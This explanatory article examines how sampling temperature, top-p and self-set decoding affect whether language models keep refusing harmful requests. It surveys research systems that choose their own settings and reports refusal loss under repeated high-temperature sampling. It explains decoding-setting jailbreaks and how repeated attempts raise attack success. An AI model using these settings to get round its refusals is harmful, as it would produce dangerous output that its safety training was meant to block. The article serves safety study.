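# Safety consequences of letting language models control their own sampling randomness

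## What is sampling randomness, and who controls it?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate software called the decoder picks one. Sampling randomness is the element of chance in that pick, and it is the main reason the same model can give different answers to the same question. People adjust it with a few numbers, the best known being temperature. Until recently, a person or company always chose these numbers before the model began to write. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models to choose them for each token as they write.

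Letting a model control its own sampling randomness matters for safety because whether it behaves as trained on a given occasion, for example by declining a dangerous request, depends partly on random sampling. The model therefore has some influence over how reliably it follows its training. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in which people changed the settings. Applying those results to models that choose their own settings requires inference.

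### From logits to a token

The model's raw output at each step is a list of scores, one for each token, which engineers call logits. A vocabulary typically holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, so the list is long. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the reason for working with scores first: a network can output any numbers it likes as logits, whereas probabilities must be positive and add up to one. A function named softmax takes care of both requirements. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total over all tokens. To apply a temperature *T*, the decoder divides every logit by *T* before it does this:

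$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here *z* with the subscript *v* is the logit of token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values sharpen the distribution, so the most probable token becomes more likely, and higher values flatten it until, in the limit, all tokens are equally likely. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and so how unpredictable the next token is, and it rises steadily with temperature. As temperature approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the most probable token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, which involves no randomness.

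*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) derives the same formula from an optimisation problem. The distribution that maximises the expected logit plus *T* times the entropy is exactly softmax with temperature *T*. Temperature therefore sets how much expected logit the decoder gives up for a more varied choice. When *T* is zero, entropy has no weight and the solution is greedy decoding.

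Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the best text. Aboulalaâ notes that it tends to fall into repetitive loops, because each highly probable token shifts the context towards the same choice again. Plain sampling can instead pick implausible tokens, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Each implausible token is unlikely, but there are many of them. If together they hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and it will influence everything the model generates after it.

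Decoders usually discard the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. But *k* is fixed, while the number of sensible continuations varies from one after "The capital of France is" to a great many after "The story begins with". Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, adapts by keeping the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, commonly 0.9 to 0.95. This set may contain one or two tokens in the first case and hundreds in the second.

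### A refusal with two tokens

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request that its developers trained it to decline. Suppose that the opening token of a refusal has a logit 4 higher than the opening token of a compliant answer, and that we can ignore all other tokens. The probability of compliance is then 1 / (1 + *e*^(4/*T*)). It depends only on the gap between the two logits, since adding the same number to both doesn't change the probability.

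| Temperature | Gap after division | Refusal | Compliance | Entropy (bits) | Compliance with top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 0.004 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.13 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 2.67 | 93.5% | 6.5% | 0.35 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.53 | 11.9% |

Between the first row and the last, the probability of compliance grows about 350 times, although the weights and the request stay the same throughout. (A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, so even at temperature 2 the choice is far from even.)

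Unlike the other columns, the last column shows compliance becoming impossible instead of merely unlikely. At temperature 1, the refusal token alone holds 98.2% of the probability, more than the required 95%, so the decoder excludes the other token. At temperature 2, the refusal token holds only 88.1%, so the decoder has to add the other token to reach 95%, and compliance keeps its full 11.9%. The switch happens at a temperature of about 1.36, where the probability of compliance jumps from zero to 5%. With a top-p cutoff, a slight increase in temperature can therefore have no effect or make a previously impossible output possible.

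These figures assume that the decoder applies temperature first and top-p afterwards. Aboulalaâ describes this order as usual but only a convention. In Ji and colleagues' definition, top-p selects the set from the model's unmodified probabilities, and temperature then applies inside that set. The set then contains only the refusal token at every temperature. At temperature 2 and top-p 0.95, the model would therefore comply in 11.9% of cases under the first order and in none under the second. Anyone who compares results from different software needs to know which order each program uses.

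Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens, so refusal remains more likely than compliance at any temperature, and the probability of compliance can approach 50% but not reach it. With a real vocabulary, a very high temperature would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens more likely, and the answer would turn to nonsense long before that point. One token also doesn't determine a whole response, since a model can open with an apology and then comply, or start to comply and then stop.

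A jailbreak is an input or setting that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks change only the decoding settings. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, under a stated rule for counting success. The same arithmetic shows how much that rule can change the rate. If the opening token alone determined whether the model complied, a single attempt at temperature 1 would succeed 1.8% of the time. If the attacker could try ten times and any success counted, the attack would succeed in about 17% of cases at temperature 1 and about 72% at temperature 2.

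### Three meanings of control

Saying that a model "controls its randomness" could mean that it shapes the logits, chooses the decoding settings, or chooses the random number used to draw each token. The safety question concerns the choice of decoding settings, which is easy to confuse with the other two.

Every trained model already shapes its logits. Training a model to refuse more firmly widens the gap between the logits of different tokens, and with two tokens, a gap of 8 at temperature 1 gives exactly the same probabilities as a gap of 4 at temperature 0.5. Letting a model set its temperature may therefore add little if it would otherwise sample at temperature 1 with no cutoff, since it can already get the probabilities it needs through its logits. But most models don't run that way. Whoever fixes the settings can change the probabilities after the model produces its logits, for example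 by choosing greedy decoding, which turns a 98.2% chance of an opening refusal token into a certainty. A model that sets its own temperature controls this last step. We can't work out from the formula alone which temperatures a trained model would choose.

The sampler uses the random number, which carries no information about language, only after the settings have fixed the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The token whose piece the dart hits comes next. In the two-token case at temperature 1, the refusal piece runs from 0 to 0.982, so a dart at 0.9 gives a refusal. At temperature 2, the refusal piece ends at 0.881, so the same dart gives compliance.

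Computers normally generate random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers every time. In an example from Raschka (2026), the seed 99 always continues "The weather today is cold and" with "grey". Some providers let users fix the seed. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes this option but warns that the model makes only a "best effort" to produce the same output, which is not guaranteed.

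Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now uses this kind of control on a large scale. According to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a secret key and the preceding few words replace the random number that would otherwise decide between, say, "overcast" and "grey". Anyone with the key can later check whether a text fits the pattern. The company reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, as one would expect if only the source of the random number changes. Controlling the random number also gives less power than controlling the settings, because the number can select only among tokens that the settings allow. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature at 1, no random number produces compliance in the example.

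Choosing the settings comes between these two operations. The settings determine how long each piece of the line is, without changing the logits. Self-set decoding is any arrangement in which the model's own computation or output determines the settings.

### Who sets the values today

Who controls the sampling settings depends on how the model is accessed. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download, also runs the decoder and can set any temperature and cutoff. If the model stays on a company's servers, developers send requests through a programming interface (API) and can change only the settings that the provider accepts. Several providers have been accepting fewer settings.

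Anthropic withdrew the settings in steps. In 2025 it told developers moving to Claude Haiku 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. The reference for its software library lists top-p and top-k as deprecated, and as unsupported in models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fail with an error if they set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default.

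The current models continue the policy. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling parameters among the settings that return an error, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave all three out. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* suggests guiding the model's behaviour through the prompt instead. The Sonnet and Haiku guides give no reason for the change, so they are not evidence that it is a safety measure.

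Developers can still change the values on some older Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* warns that text from these models may not reliably carry the watermark when a request uses non-default values. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) repeat the warning for Sonnet 4.6 in a November 3 entry. Changing the values can thus interfere with the watermark, which acts only on the random number.

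OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer, generally do not accept the settings either. According to a forum member's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models "generally allow no sampling parameters", with an exception for GPT-5.2 when the developer sets its reasoning effort to "none". The table, which covers models from o1 to GPT-5.2, is unofficial, but OpenAI documents the same rule for GPT-5.4. Temperature and top-p work only when reasoning effort is "none", and using them at any other level produces an error.

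OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the sampling parameters for Claude Sonnet 5 instead of returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A researcher who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter, expecting near-identical answers, could unknowingly collect data at a different temperature.

When a provider rejects the user's sampling values, the choice passes to the provider, but not necessarily to the model. Anthropic lets Claude Fable 5.2 decide when and how much to think before it answers, while the developer sets only a general level of effort, but the company's migration guides describe nothing similar for temperature or top-p. Self-set decoding in the strict sense comes from research systems such as AutoDeco, a 2025 design in which the model predicts a temperature and a top-p value for each token as it writes.

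## How do models learn to set their own decoding settings?

Most self-set decoding methods attach a small extra network, called a head, to an existing language model. The head calculates a temperature from the model's hidden state, which is the list of numbers that the model computes from the text so far and also uses to calculate the logits. Training the head is difficult because a text shows which token came next but not what the temperature should have been. Developers therefore need some indirect sign that one temperature was better than another.

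An early method learned from comparisons between whole responses, while later designs use other signals. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.0-8B-Instruct a head that chose among several preset temperatures, either once per response or for every token. For each prompt, the model generated several responses at temperatures drawn from the head's current probabilities. A reward model (a network that scores responses) or a check of the answer identified the best and worst responses. Training made the head more likely to choose the temperatures that produced the best response and less likely to choose those that produced the worst. The head learned to choose low temperatures for mathematics, higher ones for stories and intermediate ones for general requests.

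### AutoDeco

AutoDeco learns from the tokens of worked solutions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, introduced it in October 2025, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) published a revised version at the machine learning conference ICLR. It adds two heads, each a network with two layers. At step *t*, the temperature head reads the hidden state *h* and predicts a temperature. The top-p head then reads the same hidden state together with that temperature and predicts a cutoff:

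$$\hat T_t = f_T(h_t), \qquad \hat P_t = f_P(h_t, \hat T_t)$$

The model divides its logits by the predicted temperature, applies the predicted cutoff, and then draws a token. Because the temperature is applied before the cutoff, raising it slightly can make a previously excluded token possible.

The cutoff causes a problem in training. A network learns by small adjustments that reduce an error, which only works if the error changes gradually with the network's output. With ordinary top-p, moving *p* from 0.90 to 0.91 usually leaves the same tokens in the set, so the error stays the same and gives no direction for improvement. At certain values a token enters the set all at once. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the hard cutoff during training with a soft one. They sort the tokens from most to least probable, compute the running total *c* of their probabilities, and multiply each token's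 probability by

$$m = \exp\left(-\alpha \cdot \max(0,\ c - \hat P_t)\right)$$

before rescaling everything to add up to one. Tokens within the cutoff keep their full weight, and the others fade out at a speed set by *α*. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and the head predicts a top-p of 0.85. A hard cutoff removes the last two. With *α* at 30, the soft version multiplies their probabilities by about 0.05 and 0.01. If the head predicts 0.86 instead, the first of these factors rises to 0.07, so even a small change in the prediction affects the error.

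That error is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the adjusted distribution gives to the next token in the worked solution. It pushes the temperature in a predictable direction. Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, derive how a token's log-probability changes with temperature:

$$\frac{d}{dT}\log P(v) = -\frac{1}{T^2}\left(z_v - \bar z\right)$$

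Here *z̄* is the average logit, weighted by the current probabilities. Raising the temperature makes a token more likely only if its logit is below this average. Training therefore lowers the temperature when the solution continues with the model's top-ranked token, and raises it when the solution continues with a token the model gave a low probability. Over many examples, the head learns which hidden states tend to occur when the top-ranked token is correct.

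Without correction, this process trains the head to predict temperatures that are too low, because the model's first choice is already right for many tokens and the best temperature there is close to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore mask (ignore) the loss at a random share of these easy positions, for example 60%. They also give less weight to tokens to which the model assigned very low probability, which would otherwise teach the head to predict extreme temperatures. The masking could make refusals less reliable, because a firmly trained refusal probably begins with an easy token, where a low temperature helps, and masking reduces how strongly the head is trained to predict low temperatures at such tokens. Nobody has measured whether this has a noticeable effect.

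The heads are trained for only 400 steps, on worked solutions that the base models generated for problems from DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset. The training data contains no refusals, conversations or harmful requests, so whatever temperature the heads predict at the start of a refusal is a generalisation from mathematics. The base model's weights stay frozen, so where refusal ranks first, the heads can change how often the decoder picks something else but can't rank compliance above refusal.

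On average, AutoDeco improves accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME, BRUMO25, HMMT25 and BeyondAIME). These are the averages in the conference version, in percent:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Temperature 1, no cutoff | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 44.67 | 43.86 | 47.05 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31.83 | 35.59 | 38.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 54.17 | 57.41 | 57.47 |
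| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 69.92 | 69.16 | 71.22 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.92 | 60.79 | 62.06 |

The 2025 preprint reported lower scores for Llama-Nemotron-8B but a similar gain, from 42.59 at temperature 1 to 46.05 with AutoDeco. The gain varies a lot between models and is almost zero for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because that model's answers are shorter, so the settings have less effect.

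Temperature 1 with no cutoff is also a fairly weak baseline. Wang and colleagues built a stronger one by searching for the best fixed temperature and top-p on the test problems themselves, which a developer could not do in practice. AutoDeco came within one point of this baseline on every model and dataset. Much of its benefit may therefore come from finding the right overall level of randomness for a task rather than from varying it between tokens. The best level differs between tasks. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, the best fixed values were a temperature of 0.8 and top-p of 0.9 on BRUMO25, but 0.3 and 0.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

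Outside mathematics, Wang and colleagues tested GPQA-Diamond, the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the programming test LiveCodeBench and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output. Average gains over temperature 1 ranged from 0.3 to 3.4 points. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the gain fell from 4.4 points in the preprint to 1.6 in the conference version. IFEval is the closest of these to a safety test because it measures whether a trained behaviour persists under sampling. Llama-Nemotron-8B scored 71.5% with greedy decoding, 65.3% at temperature 1 and 71.0% with AutoDeco. In this case, heads trained only on mathematics recovered nearly all the reliability lost by sampling at temperature 1. This is mildly encouraging for refusals, although following a formatting instruction and declining a dangerous request are different behaviours.

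Wang and colleagues report that the heads add only 1 to 2% to latency and use about 4 megabytes of extra memory. Either head alone raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME score by about 3 to 3.5 points, which was most of the benefit of using both. They also found that AutoDeco sometimes adjusted its predicted decoding settings when prompted for more or less variety.

### Introspective LLM

AutoDeco adds heads to a finished model. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues instead train the temperature head and the language model together. Their system, Introspective LLM, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The only training signal is whether the final answer is correct.

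Generation becomes a chain of paired choices. For a prompt *x*, the probability of producing a particular text *y* along with a particular series of temperatures *T* is

$$P(y, T \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} G(T_i \mid h_i, T_{i-1}) \cdot M(y_i \mid h_i, T_i)$$

where *n* is the number of tokens and *i* counts them. *G* is the temperature policy, a learned rule that maps the hidden state to a temperature. *M* is the language model, which samples a token at that temperature. Writing the process as a product lets training assign credit to temperatures and tokens separately.

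The temperature policy first decides at random whether to change the temperature, with a probability that depends on the hidden state. If it makes no change, the previous temperature remains. Otherwise, it draws a number *z* between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, which can favour the middle, one end or both ends of that interval. The hidden state determines the shape of the distribution. The new temperature is 0.6 + 0.9*z*, so it always stays between 0.6 and 1.5. Before training, the policy has a 50% chance of choosing a new temperature, and every value in the range is equally likely.

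The model attempts each problem eight times and learns from the results. Each attempt receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the correct ones get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Zhou and colleagues first update the language model, treating the temperatures as given, and then update the temperature policy, treating the tokens as given. If both changed at once, each would have to learn while the other's behaviour kept shifting. All the temperatures in an attempt share the same advantage, so training has no direct information about which of them helped.

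On Qwen3-4B-Base, Introspective LLM averaged 40.9% across six mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and Omni-Math). Models that Zhou and colleagues trained at fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 averaged 37.6%, 38.5% and 39.6%. The difference was larger in the share of AIME, AMC and MATH-500 problems solved at least once in eight attempts, which was 73.5% with the learned policy and at most 68.4% with a fixed temperature.

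Some of these differences are based on few problems. AIME 2024 has only 30, and the rise from 14.6% at the best fixed temperature to 19.2% amounts to 11 more correct answers in 240 attempts. On MATH-500, the gain was 0.7 points. Zhou and colleagues also tested Introspective LLM on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the programming test HumanEval, where it scored 1.1 to 3.1 points higher than a model trained at temperature 1.

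The learned policy uses higher temperatures on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", where the reasoning could take several directions, and lower temperatures during calculation and in the final answer. The policy can also leave the temperature unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues removed this option and drew a new value for every token, the 4B model's average on three benchmarks fell from 50.8% to 47.9%, below the 49.4% it achieved with one temperature per prompt.

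Temperature can change behaviour a lot even within a bounded range. In the two-token refusal example with no cutoff, the probability of compliance is 0.13% at temperature 0.6 and 6.5% at 1.5, about 50 times as high. Introspective LLM could also change refusals through its training, which changes the language model's weights and therefore its logits. If a model trained this way refused less often, an evaluator would have to find out whether the temperature or the weights were responsible. AutoDeco could change refusals only through the decoding settings.

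### Other policies trained on rewards

Two further systems keep the language model frozen but train a policy by reinforcement learning. In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, by Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), the policy takes as input the hidden state and the number of tokens left before a length limit, and picks one of four temperature settings for each token. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored about 72% with greedy decoding and 82% with the policy. With only the next token's entropy as input, the policy reached 72%, so the hidden state must carry useful information beyond how uncertain the model is. Su and colleagues looked for a simple rule that would explain the policy's choices but did not find one, which makes it harder to predict what such a policy would do with a harmful request.

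During training, Su and colleagues also skip every token to which the model already gives more than 95% probability, to keep learning stable. The opening refusal token in the earlier example has a probability of 98.2%, so the policy would receive no direct feedback on its choice at that token, even if the training data included harmful requests.

Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, train a policy to choose decoding settings for summaries, rewarding it with a score that combines overlap with a reference summary, length, coverage, repetition and completeness. For each token, the policy draws a temperature between 0.2 and 1.2 and a top-p between 0.8 and 1. On summaries of book chapters by Granite-3.3-2B, the score was 0.277, against 0.212 at a fixed temperature of 0.3. The policy was trained to raise this same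 score, so the gain is little evidence of better quality in general. On scientific articles, a policy trained on the full score achieved a gain of 28% over the fixed temperature, while one trained on overlap alone did no better than the fixed temperature. The choice of reward strongly affects what the policy learns, and none of the rewards here includes a term for safe behaviour.

### Choosing a temperature only during training

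Dang and colleagues' system, TAMPO, also learns temperatures from rewards, but it chooses them only during training. A separate table holds a probability for each of ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. After a short warm-up, TAMPO draws one temperature for each training step, and the model generates all its attempts at that temperature.

To update the table, TAMPO calculates how likely each attempt would have been at every temperature on the list. Except in unusual cases, an attempt's likelihood rises with temperature up to some point and then falls. TAMPO adds weight to the temperatures that make the attempt most likely if it did better than the others in its group, and removes weight from them if it did worse. The model doesn't need to generate any additional text.

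Dang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it at a fixed temperature of 1. It averaged 44.5% across AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC 2023, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, compared with 42.6% for the best fixed training temperature. They also report a gain of one point on ECQA, a test of common-sense reasoning. A well-chosen training temperature can therefore improve a model even when it is later used at a fixed temperature. This may explain part of Introspective LLM's advantage, since the fixed-temperature models it was compared with differed from it in training as well as in use. But the benefit isn't guaranteed. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, TAMPO averaged 38.8%, less than training at a fixed temperature of 1.2.

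After training, a TAMPO model does not control its decoding settings. Whoever runs it sets the temperature, as with an ordinary model, so testing its refusals would not show how self-set decoding affects them.

### Predicting a setting from the prompt

A simpler policy chooses the settings once, based on the prompt, and keeps them for the whole response. Su and colleagues also built one that picks a complete decoding method, such as greedy or top-p. It gained 1.2 points on MATH, much less than the token-level policy, and 3.1 on CodeContests, a set of programming problems.

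*Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (Kong and Lin, 2026) bases the temperature on the social situation a prompt suggests. Its Scenario-Actor takes hidden states from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and uses them to place the prompt among nine kinds of situation, which it learned from about 34,000 prompts labelled by GPT-4o. Kong and Lin assign each kind a temperature by hand, from 0.3 for "rigorous" to 1.5 for "playful", and the system blends these values according to the prompt's position. In multi-turn conversations, it can set a new temperature each turn.

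Scenario-Actor did well on the tasks it was designed for. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, it won 30.0% of comparisons, against 25.7% for the best fixed temperature. It also scored highest on AgentSense, a test of social interaction, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but its lead over a fixed temperature of 0.7 was not statistically significant on either.

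The system reached only 65.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 77.2% for greedy decoding. It had placed just 5% of these problems closest to "rigorous" and 26.5% closest to "adversarial", so it chose temperatures between 0.82 and 0.88 where lower ones would have worked better. This is the clearest example so far of a learned setting reducing accuracy on unfamiliar input. Jailbreak prompts are often deliberately unlike ordinary requests, so a similar misreading is plausible. The "adversarial" label does not in itself protect against jailbreaks. It corresponds to a dimension in a psychological classification of social situations, has a temperature of 0.75, and was not tested against them.

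### Asking for a temperature in words

All the systems described so far need an additional trained component. *Getting an LLM to Set Its Own Temperature* (Parhar, 2025) describes ThermoAsk, which doesn't. The model requests a temperature in its text or through a tool call (a structured message that other software acts on), and the software changes the setting.

Parhar's motivating example is a request for a random whole number from 1 to 20. At temperature 1, the small model Phi-2 picks some numbers much more often than others. An extremely high temperature would make the numbers about equally likely, as long as the decoder allows only valid ones. A model that has learned what temperature does could set a high value just before the number and a lower one for the surrounding text. Parhar demonstrated the idea with Qwen2.5-7B on a prompt that asked for a calculation followed by an abstract poem,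 but reported no benchmark results.

The request appears in the transcript, so software can record it, limit it or refuse it before it takes effect. But the temperature now depends on text the model generates, which a user can try to influence directly.

### How the designs compare

In the table below, "visible" means that a reader of the transcript could see which settings the model chose. Whoever runs the software could record the settings in every case.

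| Design | What decides | How often | What it learns from | Is the choice random? | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Head on the hidden state | Per token or per response | Better and worse responses | In training, but not normally in use | No |
| AutoDeco | Two heads on the hidden state | Every token | Next tokens in mathematics solutions | No | No |
| Introspective LLM | Head on the hidden state | Every token, with the option of no change | Correct mathematics answers | Yes | No |
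| Su and colleagues, token level | Network reading the hidden state and remaining length | Every token | Correct mathematics answers | Yes | No |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Network reading the hidden state, logits and entropy | Every token | Scores for summaries | Yes | No |
| TAMPO | Table of probabilities outside the model | Each training step, never in use | Temperatures that suit successful attempts | Yes | No |
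| Scenario-Actor | Network reading the prompt, with temperatures set by hand | Per prompt or turn | Labelled situations | No | No |
| ThermoAsk | The model's own text | Whenever it asks | No additional training | Yes, if the request is sampled | Yes |

An evaluator should interpret the settings differently if the policy chooses them at random. Suppose a policy picks temperature 0.6 half the time and 1.5 the other half. In the two-token example, the overall probability of compliance is 3.3%, the average of the probabilities at the two temperatures. A fixed temperature of 1.05, the average of the two, would give only 2.2%. An evaluator who looks only at average temperatures could therefore underestimate the risk.

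The benchmarks used for these systems measure mathematics, programming, knowledge, summarization, story writing, instruction following and conversation. None of them tests refusal, honesty or resistance to jailbreaks, and no separate safety evaluation of any of the systems appears to have been published since. The closest work is *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which tries to preserve refusals under high-temperature sampling but does not study models that choose their own temperature.

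Zhou and colleagues warn that adaptive exploration could produce more "incorrect or unsafe intermediate outputs" where no reliable check exists, and they advise caution in open-ended or safety-critical uses. Their training method works because mathematics answers can be checked automatically. Whether a model should have refused a request is often a matter of judgement, so a developer training a temperature policy on refusals would first need a dependable way to score them.

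## How much does refusal depend on the decoding settings?

The closest evidence on how self-set decoding might affect refusals comes from experiments in which researchers fix one temperature for a whole response and count how often a model still refuses. In the experiments below, researchers chose a few temperatures in advance and did not search for the most damaging one. Models kept most of their refusals on any single attempt, but a sizeable minority of refused requests got through when researchers tried several times.

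### How many refusals survive sampling

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard and colleagues took the requests that a model refuses under greedy decoding and sampled new answers to them. They tested seven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts from JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. A model should refuse about half of these prompts. The rest are harmless and test whether it refuses too much.

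Each model gave one greedy answer per prompt and ten sampled answers at each of three temperatures, with at most 128 tokens per answer. Three classifier models voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and a separate detector flagged garbled text, which counted as neither a refusal nor a coherent answer. In a check of 50 answers, the vote matched the majority of three human readers on 45. In the other five, the classifiers labeled the answer a refusal and most readers did not, so the results may slightly overstate how often the models still refused.

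When models refused a prompt under greedy decoding, they also refused it in a single sample 96.8% of the time at temperature 1.0, 95.1% at 1.5 and 91.9% at 2.0, averaged across models and test sets. But with ten samples per prompt at temperature 2.0, they gave at least one coherent non-refusal for between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model. The table below combines the three test sets and counts every prompt equally, so its averages differ slightly from those above.

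| Model | Refusals surviving one sample, temperature 1 | Same, temperature 2 | Prompts with a non-refusal in ten samples, temperature 1 | Same, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 90.9% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4% | 93.1% | 10.9% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.0% | 85.0% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 97.1% | 93.7% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 94.5% | 87.0% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
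| Gemma-4-12B | 97.7% | 95.5% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 15.6% |

Ten samples give each prompt ten chances to fail, so the failure rate per prompt is higher than the failure rate per sample. How much higher depends on whether the failures fall on the same prompts each time. Gemma-4-E4B lost 13% of its refusals at temperature 2. If the same 13% of prompts failed every time, ten samples would expose only those. If every prompt had an independent 13% chance of failing on each sample, 75% of prompts would fail at least once. The measured 38.2% lies between the two, which means that some refusals are much less stable than others. (The comparison is approximate, because a garbled answer counts as a lost refusal but not as a coherent non-refusal.)

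The single-sample figure describes what happens when a user asks once, while the ten-sample figure is closer to the risk from a user who keeps asking. The ten-sample figure is well above zero even at temperature 1.

Losing some refusals does not reduce safety, since about one in nine of the greedy refusals was for a prompt that the test sets label as harmless. The published figures imply that at temperature 2, Qwen2.5-7B kept 92.5% of its refusals of harmful requests but only about 72% of its refusals of harmless ones. A response that isn't a refusal can also be harmless. Howard and colleagues examined 31 unusual prompts where the greedy answer starts as if to comply and then declines. At temperature 2, a third of the samples for these prompts were coherent non-refusals, but only a tenth were harmful.

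Sampling also creates refusals. Qwen2.5-7B refused 78.4% of the harmful requests under greedy decoding and 75.7% at temperature 2. It lost some refusals but also refused in about 15% of samples for harmful requests it had answered under greedy decoding. Across all models and test sets, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by an average of 3 percentage points between greedy decoding and temperature 2, much less than the 8.1% of refusals that were lost. An evaluator who compares only overall refusal rates would miss most of the changes.

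All these results also depend on cutoffs. Six of the models ran with their usual top-p of 0.8 or 0.95 and a top-k of 20 or 64. With its default top-p of 0.9 and no top-k, Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text in 70.5% of answers at temperature 1.5 and in nearly all of them at 2.0, so Howard and colleagues switched it to p-less sampling, a cutoff that adapts to the shape of the distribution. A model that raised its own temperature this far without a suitable cutoff would probably produce nonsense rather than dangerous advice. But AutoDeco predicts both the temperature and the cutoff, so it could in principle combine a high temperature with a cutoff that keeps the text readable.

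### Prompts that flip between runs

Many deployed models run at temperatures of 1 or below. Larsen (2026) studied this range in *The Instability of Safety* by sending 876 harmful requests, without jailbreak wording, to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures and no top-p or top-k cutoff, which produced 70,080 responses in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

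A prompt flips if its five responses at one temperature don't all receive the same label. These are the shares of prompts that flipped:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

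More than half of the average increase occurs between temperatures 0 and 0.3, so low temperatures are not a close substitute for greedy decoding. A policy of usually setting the temperature to 0.3 for refusals would still leave many of these prompts unstable.

The rate at temperature 0 is surprising because the seed should not affect greedy decoding. Larsen found two causes. The first is that the models did not always produce the same text. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen thinks rounding is the likely reason. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order between runs, which can slightly change the rounded result. When two tokens have almost equal logits, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

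The other cause was the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and so sometimes labeled identical text differently. Among prompts with five identical responses, its labels differed for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 1 of 643 with Llama 3.1 8B. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore come from the judge alone, and the number would be about 50 if the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts. The judge accounts for very few of Llama's flips. The increase from 7.8% to 19.4% is thus better evidence about temperature than either figure alone, although judge errors may also vary with temperature.

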